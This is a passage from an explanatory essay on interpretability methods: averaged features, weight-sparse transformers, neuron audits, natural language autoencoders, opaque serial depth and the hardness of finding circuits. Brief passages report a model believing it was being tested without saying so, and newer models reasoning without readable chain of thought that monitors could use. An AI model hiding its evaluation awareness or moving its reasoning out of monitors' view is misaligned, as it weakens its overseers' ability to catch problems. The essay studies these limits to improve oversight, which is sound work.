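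One remedy is to average the activity over a whole message before looking for features. In one test, a model asked for the highest number below 100 that doesn't contain a 9 wrongly answered 95. The strongest features for individual tokens were about digits and arithmetic, while the strongest averaged feature was about incorrect answers in number puzzles. Claude Sonnet 4.6, acting as judge, preferred the averaged features as a complete description of a message 77% of the time. These coarser features are easier to read but leave out more detail about the particular message. The judge could pick the right message out of ten 74% of the time using averaged features, compared with 95% using single-token features.

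### Networks trained to be readable

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, change the training instead. After every update, they set all but the largest weights to zero, until only about one weight in a thousand is left in the sparsest models. Each neuron then has few connections, which makes it harder for the model to spread a concept over many neurons.

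Gao and colleagues trained sparse models on Python code and gave them 20 simple tasks with two possible answers. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit, meaning the smallest set of nodes that can still perform the task when every other node is frozen at its average value. Each node is as small as possible, such as a single neuron. The circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense models that predicted code equally well.

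The circuit that closes a string with the right quotation mark has 12 nodes and nine connections. In the first layer, one neuron is active at any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Ten layers later, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string, where it determines which mark the model predicts. When Gao and colleagues removed only the nodes in a task's circuit, the model did badly on the task.

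A second circuit, with seven nodes and four connections, decides whether a list of lists needs one closing bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages the signal over the text so far, and treats a high average as a sign of nesting. A reader can see that this is a bad way to count, because the same number of brackets gives a lower average in a longer text. Two opening brackets average 0.2 over 10 tokens but 0.02 over 100. Gao and colleagues predicted that the model would get long nested lists wrong, and it did. Such lists also fooled dense models of similar ability.

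An execution check would not have found this fault, because the model averages correctly. Gao and colleagues found it because they knew what the step was for. The engineer had the same advantage with the misplaced OR gate in the parity chain.

Making a model sparser while keeping its total number of weights fixed shrinks its circuits but makes it worse at predicting text. Larger models do better on both measures, but Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, while the models people use have billions. The researchers describe sparse models as extremely inefficient to train and run, and think these models are unlikely ever to match the most capable systems. Explaining a circuit took a researcher about a day, and the team hand-picked the three circuits they studied because these looked simple.

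The lawyer's firm probably wouldn't accept a much worse evaluator just because it was readable, but it might accept a sparse model trained to mirror the evaluator it already has. Gao and colleagues tried this with "bridges", which translate between the activity of a dense model and a sparse one at each layer, but their results are preliminary. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that a substantial share of the nonzero weights can be explained individually in sparse models, but not in dense ones.

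### Reading the neurons of ordinary models

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026) disputes the premise behind most of this work. Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for unreadable neurons and that ordinary networks are legible as they stand. A preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, treated each neuron's positive and negative outputs separately. It found that about 90% of neurons had one main job, often with small related offshoots, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

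The disagreement is partly about what counts as one job. Cammarata describes a neuron that detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". A researcher who saw only the finished neuron might think it had two unrelated jobs, but its history connects them. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns against relying on the exact percentages, because they depend on how many weak activations one includes.

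A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reports that neurons are sparse, that short descriptions fit them, and that these descriptions predict when they will be active. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), the blogger testingthewaters highlights the finding that deleting the weakest 92% of neuron activations in one kind of model raised its prediction error by only 2.9%. The blogger asks which texts the results come from and proposes harder ones, such as nonsense, attempts to trick the model, and patterns it can learn only from the prompt. The blogger also suggests testing whether an explanation predicts the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt would.

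If Cammarata is right, Smolensky's view that concepts exist only as patterns over many units is wrong for a large part of modern networks, and somebody could probably say what unit 3,071 is for. That would be progress, because the lawyer could then label the values in her trace. But the trace would not be much shorter, and she would still need to know which of the many active neurons mattered to the score and how they combined.

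Researchers can also find meaning where there isn't any. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. This was a statistical error, since some regions will pass by chance if enough are tested. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) points to similar results for neural networks. Several popular methods, including sparse autoencoders and some that test for causes, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing.

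Méloux and colleagues recommend treating an explanation as a statistical estimate, with a stated uncertainty, and testing it against explicit alternatives. The account of modular addition does well by this standard because it gives a formula for every score and correctly predicts the effect of removing parts of the network. A label such as "responds to one-sided contracts", based on a few dozen examples, does much worse.

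### Translating activity into text

By the end of 2025, some of the people who had worked hardest on complete explanations had changed direction. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that the Google DeepMind team Nanda leads had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems that bear directly on making AI safe, with regular measurements of progress.

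Anthropic's team followed a year later. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team's main aim had been to understand networks fully by splitting them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. It now concentrates on work that could help with safety within 6 to 18 months. A complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating a model's internal activity into text is proving tractable. Anthropic already uses monitors built on such translations in production, although Lindsey doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

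*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one way to translate a model's internal activity into text. The method trains two copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives the list of numbers that makes up the model's activity at one point and writes a description of it. The second, the reconstructor, estimates the numbers from the description alone. Training rewards the pair when the estimate is close to the original.

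Asking for text from which a network's activity can be reconstructed is much easier than asking for a mechanism, because nobody has to decide in advance what the parts of the network are, and a computer can score every attempt. But the training doesn't explicitly reward truth. If the verbalizer wrote "the supplier is Danish" whenever the activity represented a missing termination clause, and the reconstructor had learned to undo this, it would recover the activity just as accurately. Both modules begin as copies of a model that uses words in their ordinary sense, which makes such a private code less likely but doesn't rule it out.

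Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore had to test the descriptions separately. Across three Claude models, the descriptions became more informative as training went on, revealing facts about a user, such as occupation, that the model could infer from the conversation. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, they also revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't mention this, and other methods supported the finding. On a benchmark where AI agents have to find what is wrong with a deliberately misaligned model, agents with access to the descriptions did better than those without. These tests show that the descriptions are useful for investigating a model, but they don't show that any given sentence is accurate.

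Simpler tools translate a model's internal activity into single words. The October issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) presents an improved "lens", a fixed linear map for each layer that turns the activity there into the concepts the model represents at that point. This lens reveals the intermediate results of the model's reasoning more reliably than two earlier lenses.

Suppose a tool like this were applied to the evaluator halfway through the lawyer's draft and produced the sentence "there is no way to end this agreement early". She could check that against the contract, whether or not the translation was faithful. But she couldn't infer that the missing clause lowered the score, because the sentence describes the network's state at one moment, and a step also needs a link to what comes next. To establish that link, somebody would have to change the network's activity and see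 whether the score changed, or, without using any interpretability tools, edit the draft and run the evaluator again.

### How much a model can do between readable outputs

Before answering a hard question, many language models write out intermediate results in ordinary text, called a chain of thought. If some of the work has to pass through this text, people can read at least part of the computation.

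Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed their depth calculations for Gemma 3 to measure this. They treat the whole process of answering as one large circuit and mark some of its values as interpretable, such as the tokens a model reads and writes. The opaque serial depth is the greatest depth of computation between a marked value and the marked values it depends on. It is an upper limit on how many operations can follow one another without readable output in between.

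For Gemma 3, every token counts as readable, so the opaque serial depth is the depth of the computation for one token. For the 27-billion-parameter model it is at most $11{,}322 + 20\log_2 T$, where T is the number of tokens in the text so far. At the maximum text length, this bound is 11,662, the figure given earlier. Doubling the length adds 20 to the bound.

Other designs allow far more. In the table, L is the number of layers, D is the length of the list of numbers that represents a token, and $T_{\text{cot}}$ is the number of steps of thought before the answer:

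| Design | Opaque serial depth grows at most in proportion to |
|---|---|
| Transformer that writes its thoughts as tokens | $L(\log T + \log D)$ |
| Recurrent network, which carries a hidden state from token to token | $(L+T)\log D$ |
| Transformer that feeds its hidden state back in place of tokens | $L\,T_{\text{cot}}(\log T + \log D)$ |
| Model with an unreadable memory that lasts between conversations | no limit in terms of L, T and D |

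If the larger Gemma model took 1,000 reasoning steps without writing any of them down, the limit on its opaque serial depth would rise from 11,662 to about 11.7 million. Diffusion models revise a whole text at once in several rounds, but each round's draft is readable, so their opaque serial depth is only that of a single round.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also wrote a program that calculates such limits automatically. It gives 4,096 for a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights on each token, and 11,268 for the 12-billion-parameter Gemma model. They take this as a sign that mixtures of experts have lower depth. The comparison isn't quite fair because the mixture has 28 layers and the Gemma model has 48, but the mixture's limit per layer is also lower.

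All these figures are upper limits, and some computations need far less depth. A network can add up one number from each of the lawyer's 5,000 tokens at a depth of 13 by adding them in pairs, as in the shallower parity circuit. The evaluator would have to write something down before scoring her draft only if judging a contract needed a depth of more than 11,662, and nobody knows how much it needs.

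Models can also learn to do more within the same limit. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. He also reports that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

The measure also depends on someone deciding what counts as readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest testing whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from the marked values, and whether training mainly pushed those values to resemble human writing. Tokens now pass the second test fairly well because models learn to write from human text. Heavy training on solving hard problems could weaken this, since it rewards any text that helps the model, even if people can't follow it.

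### How hard circuits are to find

The methods above are partly trial and error, and complexity theory gives a reason to expect this. It is NP-hard to find the smallest part of a network that still gives the same output on one input.

The proof shows that a method for finding small circuits could also find groups of people who all know one another. Suppose we have a list of people and who knows whom, and want to know whether it contains such a group of five. We can build a network with one input neuron, a neuron for each person, a neuron for each pair who know each other, and one output neuron. The input activates every person's neuron. A pair's neuron is active only if both its people's neurons are, and the output is 1 only if at least 10 pairs are active. Any part of the network that has 17 neurons and still outputs 1 must include the input, the output and at least 10 pairs, which leaves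 room for at most five people. Five people form exactly 10 pairs, so such a part exists only if five people all know one another. The same construction works for groups of any size, so a fast method for finding the smallest circuit would also solve this group-finding problem, which is a standard NP-hard problem.

The difficulty comes from the number of possible subsets of neurons, not from depth, since this network has only four layers and every connection has strength 1. Finding a part that matches the whole network on every input looks even harder, because checking one candidate may require comparing it with the network on all inputs.

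Closely related questions are easy to answer. One can start with the whole network and delete neurons one at a time, keeping the output unchanged, until no more can be deleted. With n neurons, this takes at most about n² trials for one input. The resulting circuit may be much larger than the smallest one, but removing any single neuron from it would change the output. A computer can also easily check whether any neuron is active on all of a thousand contracts with a termination clause and inactive on all of a thousand without one, by running the network on each contract. Redundancy makes the search easier too, because there are more circuits to find, but several different circuits may then explain the same output equally well.

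Finding a circuit does not guarantee that it means anything. Program obfuscation, the scrambling that ARC also has to get around, suggests that even a small circuit may have no meaning anyone can find.

But these worst cases are weak evidence about trained networks. The network of friends is hard because its builder put a hard puzzle into its connections, and an obfuscated program is unreadable because somebody worked to make it so. Ordinary training isn't designed to do either. Understanding a network also doesn't require finding the smallest circuit. Gao and colleagues learned how their model counts brackets without proving that no smaller circuit would do. NP-hardness also doesn't rule out fast methods that work on most of the networks people train.

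There is also no theorem showing that training produces networks with findable steps, so the case for that has to come from experiments. These are most convincing for behaviours like closing a quotation mark or adding two numbers, where the researchers knew the right answer beforehand and could recognise a sensible way of reaching it. With a contract score, they would not know the right answer beforehand or be able to recognise a sensible way of reaching it.
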